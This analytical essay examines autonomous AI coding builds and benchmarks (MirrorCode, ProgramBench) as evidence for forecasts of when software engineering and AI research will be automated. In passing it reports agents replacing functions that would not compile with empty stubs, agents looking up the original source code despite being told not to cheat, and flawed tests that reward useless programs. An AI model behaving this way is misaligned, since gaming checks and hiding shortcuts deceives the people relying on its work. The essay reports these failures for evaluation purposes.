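# What autonomous software builds show about when engineering and AI research will be automated

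## The builds and the forecasts they are said to inform

An autonomous build is a software project in which AI agents write the code over many hours or days, with little or no human help during the run. In 2026, groups of agents wrote several large programs this way in days or weeks. Forecasters cite such builds as evidence about when AI will automate software engineering and, after that, AI research.

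Four builds are especially well documented, each by the person who ran it. In January, Wilson Lin described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how hundreds of agents wrote a web browser from scratch at Cursor, which sells an AI code editor. In February, Nicholas Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had written a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. The other two builds were ports, which translate a working program from one programming language into another. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how agents ported Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Stephen Toub (2026) describes how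 agents ported the software underlying the coding assistant of GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt cites the C compiler as one reason he expects AI research to be automated sooner than he did before. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and SWE stands for software engineering.) The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also moved its dates earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), partly because Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the compiler, impressed one of its forecasters.

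### What surrounds the model

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to a computer. It reads files, edits them, runs commands, receives the output and goes on to the next step. Carlini notes that ordinary coding agents often do part of a long job and then stop to wait for a person.

A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software, instructions and tests around a model that keep agents working on the task. It gives the model tools, divides the work among agents, checks the results and starts a new session when an old one ends. Some companies sell harnesses as products. One of these is GitHub's Copilot runtime, which opens sessions, runs tools and sends requests to the model, so Toub was using Copilot to rebuild Copilot's own harness.

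Agents depend heavily on a test suite to find out whether their code works, which is a collection of small programs that each run the software on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one. On Linux, Bun's suite holds about 60,000 tests and makes nearly 1.4 million such comparisons. One test gives Bun a configuration file with 25,000 tables nested inside one another, and passes only if Bun returns an error message instead of crashing. The Rust version failed this test because it needed so much less memory for this kind of work that it read the whole file successfully.

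A reference implementation is an existing program whose behaviour shows what the new program should do. It can settle questions that nobody thought to write a test for, since a programmer (or an agent) can run both programs on the same input and compare the outputs. In the two ports, the reference was the old version of the product. For the compiler, Carlini used GCC, a free C compiler in use for decades. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that rewrites suit agents because the old application serves as a specification, although agents tend to miss behaviour hidden in it. With a wholly new product, people often discover what they want only by trying things out.

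### Four builds

Companies charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. The costs in the table are token charges and don't include people's time.

| Build | Task | Size | Duration | Cost | What checked the work | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's browser (Cursor) | Web browser from scratch | Over 1 million lines in 1,000 files | Close to a week | Trillions of tokens, no dollar figure | A "judge" agent after each cycle | Designed the agents' roles and prompts |
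| Carlini's compiler (Anthropic) | C compiler from scratch, able to build Linux | 100,000 lines | Two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions | Just under $20,000 | Compiler test suites, real programs, comparison with GCC | Set the goal, built the harness and the tests |
| Sumner's port of Bun | Zig to Rust | 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days | About $165,000 | Bun's existing test suite, reviewing agents | One engineer planned, supervised and read much of the code |
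| Toub's port of the Copilot runtime (GitHub) | TypeScript to Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | About three and a half months | About $120,000 | Automated tests, human review | One engineer drove the port, teammates reviewed it and built parts around it |

The builds produced very different results, but their costs per line of code were fairly close: about 20 cents for the compiler, 15 cents for GitHub's port and 31 cents for each line of Bun's original Zig.

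Carlini's agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. Their compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC for some steps. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts booting in an old 16-bit mode, with a limit of 32 kilobytes of code for that stage. The agents' compiler produces more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC instead. The agents' assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a file that runs, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. The compiler's output is also less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking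 things that had worked. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

The browser is the largest of the from-scratch builds and the one with the least published evidence of quality. Lin gives its size in lines of code, the time it took and a screenshot, but no pass rate on a test suite. The line count is a poor guide to how many web pages display correctly. Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", though he thought it better than anything earlier models could have made. The browser still came earlier than some people expected. The developer Simon Willison had predicted only days before that somebody would have an AI-built browser by 2029, as he recalls in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*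 (2026), a note on Lin's post.

Bun is a different case because people now rely on the result. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 2026. Before Sumner merged the port, it passed every test on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted. Even so, the port is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, all of which Sumner's team has since fixed. Most of these bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the agents copied a line that updated a list inside a check. Zig runs such a check in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users receive, so the list was not updated there.

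Sumner also took an active part in the port. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and for most of the 11 days that followed, watched the output of as many as 64 agents at once. When the agents went wrong, for example by substituting empty functions for ones that would not compile, Sumner changed the instructions and let the agents redo the work. Sumner estimated that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year.

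GitHub's port involved even more people. The company advertised the work as that of one engineer and a team of agents, which Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls true in a narrow sense. Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections through which other programs use the runtime, though no human read all 800,000 lines. The new code arrived in 128 pull requests (bundles of changes that colleagues can inspect before accepting them), according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub kept shipping releases throughout. Besides the tokens, the port took about three weeks of Toub's own working time by his count, Engineer's Codex reports, compared with a year or two for a whole team without agents. The port is good evidence of how much one engineer can do with agents, but weaker evidence than the compiler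 and the browser that agents could manage without the engineer.

All four builders work for companies that sell coding agents, and companies have more reason to publish a success than a failure, so we can't tell from these four successes how often such attempts fail. Carlini's account is a partial exception, because Carlini gave the same compiler task to each model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any big real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This sequence may be more useful to a forecaster than the final compiler itself, because it compares different models on the same task.

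### The milestones that forecasters try to date

"AI will automate programming" could mean many things, so forecasters use milestones with stated conditions. They define most of these by what a company would lose if it had to give something up.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project defined Automated Coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A few months earlier, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) had described an Automated Coder as a system that replaces a company's entire coding staff. Taken literally, the newer definition is easier to meet, because a company could value its agents more than its engineers while the engineers were still doing useful work.

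AI R&D parity extends the comparison from coding to all of AI research and development. A leading AI company reaches parity when losing all its human research and development staff would hurt it less than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt, who takes the idea of parity from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, includes in that staff everyone at the company who can program or has done machine-learning research. Losing them all at parity would still slow the work.

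Full AI R&D automation removes most of that allowance. Redwood Research defines full automation as the point at which firing all the humans would slow AI research and development by only about 5%.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the broadest of the milestones. The AI Futures Project defines it as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This includes work unrelated to AI development, such as law or chemistry. Greenblatt uses the same milestone and interprets it strictly, to mean that an employer would choose the AI over the best human expert in any reasonably important field of research, leaving aside physical manipulation.

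These conditions can be far apart. Suppose a company makes 100 units of research progress a year with its present staff and AI, and its agents write nearly all the code. If it laid off its software engineers, progress would drop to 90. If it stopped using AI for coding, progress would drop to 40. The company would rather lay off its engineers than stop using AI for coding, so it has passed Automated Coder.

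If the researchers leave as well, progress falls to 50 units. Although the agents can still build and run any experiment, they are poor at telling which ones deserve the company's limited supply of computer chips. Full AI R&D automation requires about 95 units, so the company is far from it. The company has passed parity if its full human staff, using the AI of 2020, would manage only 30 units, but not if they would manage 60. A figure of 60 would be hard to reconcile with how much progress the company loses when it stops using AI for coding.

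The agents in this example lack research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth the time and computing power. The AI Futures Project models taste separately from coding because better coding lets a company run its experiments faster, while better taste lets it learn more from each one. In the group's model, human researchers become obsolete only when an AI matches the taste of the best human researcher. The time from Automated Coder to that point depends partly on how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated.

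Forecasters also need a way to measure today's models, and they usually use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the trend in time horizons to a length that its forecasters guess would be enough for an Automated Coder. Agents finished one program in 11 days that would have taken engineers a year, which looks at first like a measurement of the agents' time horizon.

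Forecasting a date for automation from these builds requires further premises. The Bun port was a single, supervised task, while a time horizon describes success across many tasks. The Automated Coder milestone concerns all the coding that a company does, including work with no old version to copy and no test suite to satisfy. Later milestones depend on judgement about research, which none of the four builds required. Even a perfect measurement of what agents can do today would not give a date without an estimate of how fast they are improving.

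## The argument from long builds to earlier automation

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt explained in his post for Redwood Research how results like the C compiler had changed his forecast. He had previously given about a 15% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. Now he gave about 26%. Greenblatt did not write the argument out step by step, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

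1. Agents can now complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a person months or years, provided that the results are cheap to check and the work needs no new ideas.
2. Greenblatt did not expect them to manage this so soon.
3. The surprise is a sign of one or more of four things: models are more capable in general than he thought, their time horizons have begun to grow superexponentially, AI will speed up AI research more than he thought, or today's models have abilities that ordinary harnesses leave unused.
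4. Each of these would bring full AI R&D automation closer.
5. The evidence for later dates from the same months, above all the agents' poor judgement, does not outweigh the rest.

Conclusion: full automation by the end of 2028 is more likely than Greenblatt had thought.

Someone can accept that agents wrote a C compiler and still reject the conclusion. The third premise is the easiest to doubt, since the agents might have succeeded because of something peculiar to compilers and similar programs.

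### What the agents could do

Greenblatt calls a software task an ES task if its result is easy and cheap to verify. An ESNI task is an ES task that also needs little ideation, meaning it doesn't require ideas that aren't already on the internet. The Bun port fits this description well because it had existing tests and an old version to copy. Inventing a faster sorting algorithm would be an ES task but not an ESNI task, because a computer can time the algorithm but somebody has to think of it first.

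Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 the 50% time horizon of publicly available models on ESNI tasks was between a month and several years, assuming a good harness and a budget similar to what a person would cost. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter. He notes that the 50% figure mostly reflects differences between tasks, so an agent with a 50% horizon of a year may complete some year-long tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. This matters for the published builds because the people who ran them also chose the tasks.

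METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons on its own suite of tasks. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon on ESNI tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and thought that well over 100 times was plausible. He had expected about 4 times. At a ratio of 20, a model that could do a day's work on METR's tasks could do about a working month's on ESNI tasks. On tasks randomly chosen from AI companies' internal work, he thought the horizon was a third to a half as long as on METR's suite. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon on ESNI tasks is 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary work at the companies the forecast is about.

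Part of the estimate comes from Greenblatt's own runs, which used a harness he wrote. He gave agents two software projects large enough to take 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of it reusable. The agents' output looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On one project they matched or beat a large closed-source program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. On the other, they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The code quality was low. Greenblatt also had to remind the agents which measures mattered and tell them to keep going and clean up their code.

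Twelve months of work is a third of a 3-year project, and three months is less than 1% of a 30-year one. The agents made months of progress on these projects, but a time horizon is based on finished tasks, not partial progress. Greenblatt did not say what the projects were, so outsiders can't check his estimates. The C compiler is better evidence in this respect because people outside Anthropic have examined its code.

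The agents did far less well on a hard AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised heavily. Greenblatt put their progress at somewhere between a few days and a bit over a week of a strong professional's work. The result was easy to check here too, but the agents were held back because they were poor at finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how much time to give each one. They spent most of the run on small tweaks. Two software projects and one research task don't make a controlled comparison, and the research task left less room for improvement to begin with. Still, this comparison is the closest thing in Greenblatt's evidence to a test of what happens when checking stays easy but the task needs new ideas, and the agents' progress fell from months of work to days.

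### More capable models in general

The tasks seemed difficult to Greenblatt, and he had not thought models could do them yet. He concluded that he had underestimated both the overall capability of models and the effectiveness of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. He had earlier expected much less, predicting in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at research-engineering tasks that take a full working day.

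This inference holds only if skill at long builds rises together with skill at other work. Some of the surprise was general. Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and later Opus 4.6 also beat Greenblatt's expectations on benchmarks, and the time horizon on METR's suite doubled about every three and a half months in 2025. But the gap between ESNI tasks and METR's suite was five times as large as he had expected. That difference is specific to one kind of task, so it isn't evidence that models are better at everything.

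The inference would fail if horizons on builds kept growing while horizons on ordinary research work fell further behind. Greenblatt wrote in April that the gap between METR's suite and the companies' internal tasks did not seem to be growing rapidly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses newer data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are falling behind. At an 80% success rate, horizons on METR's tasks, estimated from models' general benchmark scores, are 33 times as long as horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. These ratios aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 2 or 3, because they use a stricter success rate and estimated horizons. Even so, one would expect a widening gap if success at builds carried over poorly to research.

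### Superexponential growth

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Greenblatt expects such growth because an agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes has no obvious limit on the length of job it can finish. Beyond some level of skill, each doubling should therefore be easier than the last.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the horizon is one month and doubles every four months. It would pass ten years after seven doublings, which would take 28 months. If each doubling after the first instead took 10% less time than the one before, the same seven doublings would take only about 21 months. The total would stay below 40 months however many more doublings followed.

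Greenblatt thinks that ESNI tasks are already well into superexponential growth, and that it started somewhat earlier than his median guess. Much of his update seems to depend on this. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had calculated that if horizons doubled every 170 days, models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026 repeated the calculation with a doubling time of 125 days and found that models would get there in February 2029. That was only about six months sooner, yet Greenblatt had moved his median for full automation two years earlier. He replied that he now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI and an earlier start to superexponential growth.

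The measurements so far are too imprecise to distinguish a steady trend from an accelerating one, because the range from a month to several years covers about five doublings. Greenblatt himself also gives a reason why research might be automated much later than software builds. Mistakes are easier to spot on ESNI tasks, so an agent needs less general ability to keep recovering from them.

If repeated measurements on one set of ESNI tasks showed a constant doubling time, that would be evidence against Greenblatt's argument. If the doubling time shrank on those tasks but stayed constant on tasks that are hard to check, he would be right about the builds, but the builds would be weak evidence of when AI will automate research.

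### Faster AI research

Agents that build software quickly could speed up the development of better AI. Greenblatt thinks ESNI tasks make up little of today's AI research, so he expects that great skill at them alone would give a moderate speedup before companies hit another limit. For a large speedup, agents would have to get better at work that is costly to check or calls for judgement, or companies would have to find new ways to turn research into tasks that agents can check.

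In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, also from April 2026, Greenblatt gives a rough formula for the effect on AI progress. Let L be the speedup of human labour. L = 4 means that AI is as useful to the staff as being able to do everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that supply doesn't change, Greenblatt estimates that research progress speeds up by a factor of L^0.55. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which gives:

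speedup of AI progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

For L = 4 this comes to about 1.75. Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its model Mythos Preview, but Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that this meant L = 4. He guessed that L was 1.55, which by the formula would make AI progress only about 18% faster. For research engineering alone he guessed 1.75, which is at most slightly ahead of the twofold speedup he had expected by early 2027, and the speedup surprised him much less than the builds did.

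Greenblatt also said that if the speedup were larger, with L at 4, his median for Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI R&D parity from five years to about 2.5. Counting from April 2026, his median date for Automated Coder would move from 2030 to the summer of 2027, and for parity from 2031 to the autumn of 2028.

Evidence for a much larger speedup appeared in November. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra concludes that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was the main reason they were still improving that fast. She infers that AI makes the company's researchers roughly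 ten times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling AI progress would need an L of only about 5.3, but the formula doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find as research speeds up, as Cotra does. Greenblatt helped with her modelling, though the conclusions are hers.

This is much better evidence for faster AI research than the builds are, because it concerns AI research itself. It would be much weaker evidence if something other than AI labour had caused the speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that computing power for experiments is a likely cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that extra labour from AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress. That would refute economists who thought a shortage of computing power would prevent any such gain, but Davidson thinks the shortage could still slow progress later.

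### Unused capability

These very large tasks needed more than a basic harness, though the one that worked was not especially complex. Greenblatt concludes that people get less out of today's models than they could. He thinks the harness matters most when a job takes up at least a third of the text a model can take in at once. Companies could also train models to work better inside large harnesses, for example to write better instructions for other agents.

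Better harnesses would bring full automation closer only if they helped with the work that agents can't yet do. Greenblatt thinks that a better harness might help moderately on METR's tasks, but that a lack of ability mostly limits models there. When he repeated his runs with different prompts and harness settings, the results changed surprisingly little. Any gain would also be partly a one-off, since a company that already has a good harness can't get the same improvement again.

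A direct test would be to run one model on the same research tasks with a plain harness and with an elaborate one. If the results were about equal, this part of the argument would fail, even if the elaborate harness helped a lot with compilers.

### Evidence for later dates

Greenblatt also lists evidence from the same period for slower automation. Most importantly, models have poor taste and judgement in many fields, and these are improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. In software too, poor judgement often limits agents on loosely specified projects, and it lowers the quality of their code even when the specification is clear.

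One possible explanation, Greenblatt suggests, is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. He estimates that pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. He also thinks pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, in which case taste could improve quickly too.

Greenblatt saw the same weakness when he tried to automate small projects in AI safety research. Agents could do fairly straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but they made poor choices and sometimes judged a result to be good when it wasn't. He often made up for this by having them work far more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. That is practical when the extra work uses only tokens, but it would be much harder if every extra experiment needed a large share of a company's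 chips.

These observations count more against full AI R&D automation than against Automated Coder, which covers only coding. Another objection, that agents finish long builds by dividing them into short pieces, would weaken the first premise.

### How large the update was

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong Greenblatt took his evidence to be. The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't. To update the odds on new evidence, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the event will happen divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't.

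- Old odds: 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.18
- New odds: 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.35
- Likelihood ratio: 0.35 / 0.18 ≈ 2

Greenblatt therefore updated as if his evidence was twice as likely in a world where full automation arrives by the end of 2028 as in a world where it doesn't. If the probabilities of seeing it were 60% and 30%, its absence would have been reason to lower his estimate from 15% to about 9%.

A ratio of 2 is fairly modest. It would raise a starting probability of 5% to just under 10%, and one of 40% to about 57%. Someone who was already sure that agents would manage such builds by early 2026, whether full automation came early or late, would have no reason to change their forecast because of the builds.

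Besides the builds, the ratio also reflects the better models, the large increase in training compute that Greenblatt expected during 2026, and the evidence for later dates. How much the builds contributed can't be determined from his figures. If they supplied half of the update, their own ratio would be about 1.4, because two pieces of evidence of that strength multiply to a ratio of 2. The builds alone would then have raised his 15% to about 20%.

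The four reasons overlap, so one also cannot give each its own ratio and multiply them all. Greenblatt explains in the Mythos post that learning of a fourfold speedup would change his dates, almost entirely because it would show that models are further along than he had realised. That mostly repeats the argument from general capability. He also warns against double counting, since his earlier forecast already assumed that AI progress would speed up as full automation came closer.

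Greenblatt's post also gives a 30% probability of AI R&D parity, the weaker milestone, by the end of 2028. This figure is easy to confuse with the 26%. Comparing it with the old 15% for full automation would give an odds ratio of 2.4, but the two probabilities are for different events.

Redwood Research puts the chance of parity at 7% by the end of 2026 and 19% by the end of 2027, with a median of early 2031. Even after the update, Greenblatt thought parity would more likely than not come after 2030. Cotra's median at the time was about a year earlier. Greenblatt described his numbers as unstable, and he had moved towards later dates in the week before he published them.

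He also cautions against subtracting one median from another to estimate the wait between two milestones. His medians for parity and Top-Expert-Dominating AI are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a wait of only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. Each step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median further out than the typical wait would suggest.

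Other forecasters have since moved their forecasts much further than Greenblatt did in April, mainly because of METR's findings about Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather have its research done by AIs alone than by the world's best human researchers without AI.

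## Cheap checking: why the builds succeed and how far the success extends

A C compiler is unusually easy to check. A script can use it to compile a test program, run the result and compare the output with GCC's within seconds, without anyone reading the code. Agents could check the two ports against the old versions in the same way. If agents succeeded mainly because checking was fast and automatic, their success is weaker evidence about work that takes a person's judgement or weeks of computing time to assess.

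AI companies train models with checks that are easy to run, and agents use such checks during a build to find and fix their own mistakes.

### Scores for training

In reinforcement learning, a company adjusts a model towards its highest-scoring attempts, so every attempt needs a score. People can't grade millions of attempts, but a computer can if the software comes with a test suite.

Such scores are much more useful when they give partial credit. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), nine models each tried to rebuild 200 existing programs, and none wrote a program that passed all of its tests. If a company had used these tasks for training and rewarded only perfect programs, all 1,800 attempts would have scored zero, and a model can't learn from attempts that all score the same. But the median program had 770 tests, so partial credit can rank an attempt that passes 600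 of them above one that passes 300. Vetto, a company that builds tasks of this kind, similarly argues in *ProgramBench Vetted* that many small checks reward an agent for partial progress, though it still has to fit all the pieces into one working program.

Companies can also produce these tasks in bulk. Yang and colleagues needed only public code that compiles into a runnable program. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 compiled each program, wrote tests for it and removed the source code. The agents wrote nearly 249,000 tests in all, and Yang and colleagues note that the same process could generate training data. Writing a program that grades research ideas is much harder.

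A model can also learn bad habits from a flawed score. Some tests check only that a program exits without crashing, so a program that does nothing can pass them. When Yang and colleagues generated tests without quality control, a deliberately useless program passed 18.5% of them on average. Automatic screening reduced this to 3.7%, and they then deleted the tests that the useless program still passed. Duplicate tests let a model earn credit for the same feature many times, so Vetto removes them.

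### Repairing mistakes during a build

An agent that writes a faulty function can run the tests, read the error message and fix the function before building on it. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates how much this could matter.

Let e be the probability that a step goes wrong, and let r be the fraction of those mistakes that the agent catches and repairs. Each step then leaves a lasting mistake with probability e(1 − r). A run of n steps succeeds if it leaves none:

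probability of success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the run length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

n ≈ ln 2 / (e(1 − r)), where ln 2 is about 0.69

For a 90% chance of success, 0.105 replaces 0.69. If 2% of steps go wrong, the results are:

| Share of mistakes caught and repaired (r) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 5 |
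| 0.9 | 350 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 3,500 | 530 |

The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in every row, yet it gets 100 times as far in the last row as in the first. To get that far without checks, it would have to make only one mistake in 5,000 steps. The length of a run alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent rarely makes mistakes or is good at repairing them.

When r is high, small differences in it greatly change the run length. If the agent caught 96% of its mistakes instead of 99%, the 3,500 steps would shrink to about 870. The run length at 90% success is between a sixth and a seventh of the length at 50%, whatever e and r are. That fits Greenblatt's much shorter 90% horizon for ESNI tasks, although the model leaves out differences between tasks.

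The model also leaves out the time that checking takes. Suppose each step takes a minute, so 3,500 steps take about 58 hours. A one-second test after every step would add about an hour. If each check were instead a day-long experiment, the checks alone would take more than nine years. Running an experiment after every 100 steps would add only 35 days, but when one failed, the agent would have to find which of the last 100 steps had gone wrong and redo everything that depended on it.

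The model is too simple, partly because it assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice, an agent that misunderstands a rule will break it everywhere the rule applies, and most of the bugs in the Bun port were of one kind. If the agent also writes its own tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into them. The model also assumes that repairs do no damage. Carlini's agents kept breaking working parts of the compiler when they fixed or added others, so their error rate probably rose as the program grew.

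The remaining assumption is that the checks miss nothing important beyond what r accounts for. Test suites miss a lot. Yang and colleagues found that in 100 of the projects in their benchmark, the developers' own tests ran only 57% of the lines of code on average, while agent-generated tests ran 80%. If mistakes are spread evenly over the code and a test catches every mistake in the lines it runs, a suite that runs 57% of the lines gives r = 0.57. An agent with a 2% error rate would then have at least an even chance of a flawless run only up to about 80 steps.

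Agents can do better than this, since a compiler rejects many mistakes before any test runs and an agent with a reference implementation can write more tests. But code can still pass the tests and be wrong, as Sumner's team found after the Bun port.

### MirrorCode

A benchmark is a fairer test than the four published builds, because its designers choose the tasks in advance and count the failures too. Two benchmarks from 2026 closely resemble the builds. In both, an agent is given a program it can run but can't read the code of, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

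Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, developed one of them, MirrorCode, with METR. It contains 25 programs, including Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters, and tools for cryptography and data compression. The agent also gets the program's documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. It can't see the original code, so it has to design the new program itself instead of translating the old one piece by piece. In this respect, the task is harder than the Bun and GitHub ports.

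The agent can check its work with very little effort. It can run the original program on any input and see the output. It also has a tool that scores its unfinished program on the visible tests, and it can keep working after seeing the score. An agent could cheat by storing the expected answers in a table, so Epoch AI hides some of the tests, 34% on average. To solve a task, the new program must match the original's output exactly on every test, including the hidden ones. Epoch AI also does the scoring on a separate system that has no copy of the original program, so an agent can't pass by calling it. When Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat, none succeeded.

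Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *Import AI* (2026) reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%, all of them simpler programs such as a calendar utility. No model could solve the hardest tasks when the benchmark came out in June.

The best-known example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At 40 hours a week, the human estimate is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent was about 6 to 49 times as fast, and its tokens cost between 37 cents and about $3 for each hour of human work. These ranges are wide because the human time was estimated rather than measured.

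The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The one failure involved an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. The task therefore doesn't count as solved under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI calls it solved in its main text and explains the failure in a note. If the 56% figure includes other near misses, the strict score is a little lower.

Opus 4.7's training data may have included the original code, because most of the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. This is the opposite of what one would expect if memorisation explained most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

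Spending more tokens doesn't guarantee a better result, and as models have improved, costs have risen in some cases and fallen in others. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that, on the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. The 19-day run, on one of the largest programs, cost $2,600 and needed no human help.

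### ProgramBench

ProgramBench has 200 programs, ranging from about 200 lines to 2.7 million. They include the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. When Yang and colleagues published the benchmark on 6 May 2026, none of the nine models they tested had fully solved any task. The best was again Opus 4.7, which passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

This result was out of date within a week. Lieret (2026), who helped create the benchmark, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task by 12 May. It did so at each of the two highest reasoning-effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. At the highest setting, it also beat Opus 4.7 on every measure.

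Scores for some later models can be misleading. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that hand certain requests to a less capable model. In independent tests, the safeguards did this on every ProgramBench task, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. A Fable 5 score from such a test therefore measures the weaker model.

One version of ProgramBench also offers a check on memorisation. Yang and colleagues required agents to use a different programming language from the original, which makes remembered code harder to copy. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the others hardly changed. The two Opus models may have relied partly on memory. They may also have been worse at the languages they had to switch to, since more than half of all runs in this version used Python.

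In another version, agents had internet access and were told not to cheat. Nine AI judges read the record of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had cheated. They flagged between 20% and 36% of the tasks for three of the four models, mostly because the agents had looked up the original source code. A copied program passes the same tests as an original one, so the tests could not detect this. The judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks. Two outputs can be compared reliably with little effort, but judging whether an agent had obtained them honestly took more effort and was unreliable.

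### Why the same model scored 56% and zero

Opus 4.7 took both tests, so the difference between its scores must come from the tests or from how the researchers ran the model.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests that the agent can run | About two-thirds of them | None |
| Requirement for solving a task | Every test passes | Every test passes |
| Limit on each attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
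| What Opus 4.7 spent | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
| Share that Opus 4.7 solved | 56% | 0% |

The pass threshold can't explain the gap, because both benchmarks require every test to pass. At most, a few near misses like gotree might have raised the MirrorCode figure.

Program size probably isn't the main reason either. ProgramBench includes some enormous programs, but half have fewer than about 8,600 lines, roughly half the size of gotree. Opus 4.7 failed on all of the small ones too.

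The difference in spending looks more important. Opus 4.7 spent 66 times as much on gotree as on the average ProgramBench task. But in 98.1% of ProgramBench runs, the agent submitted its program before it reached the official limits on time or steps, and Yang and colleagues conclude that these limits didn't hold the models back. A longer time limit alone would therefore have changed little, though the agents might still have done better if they had kept working.

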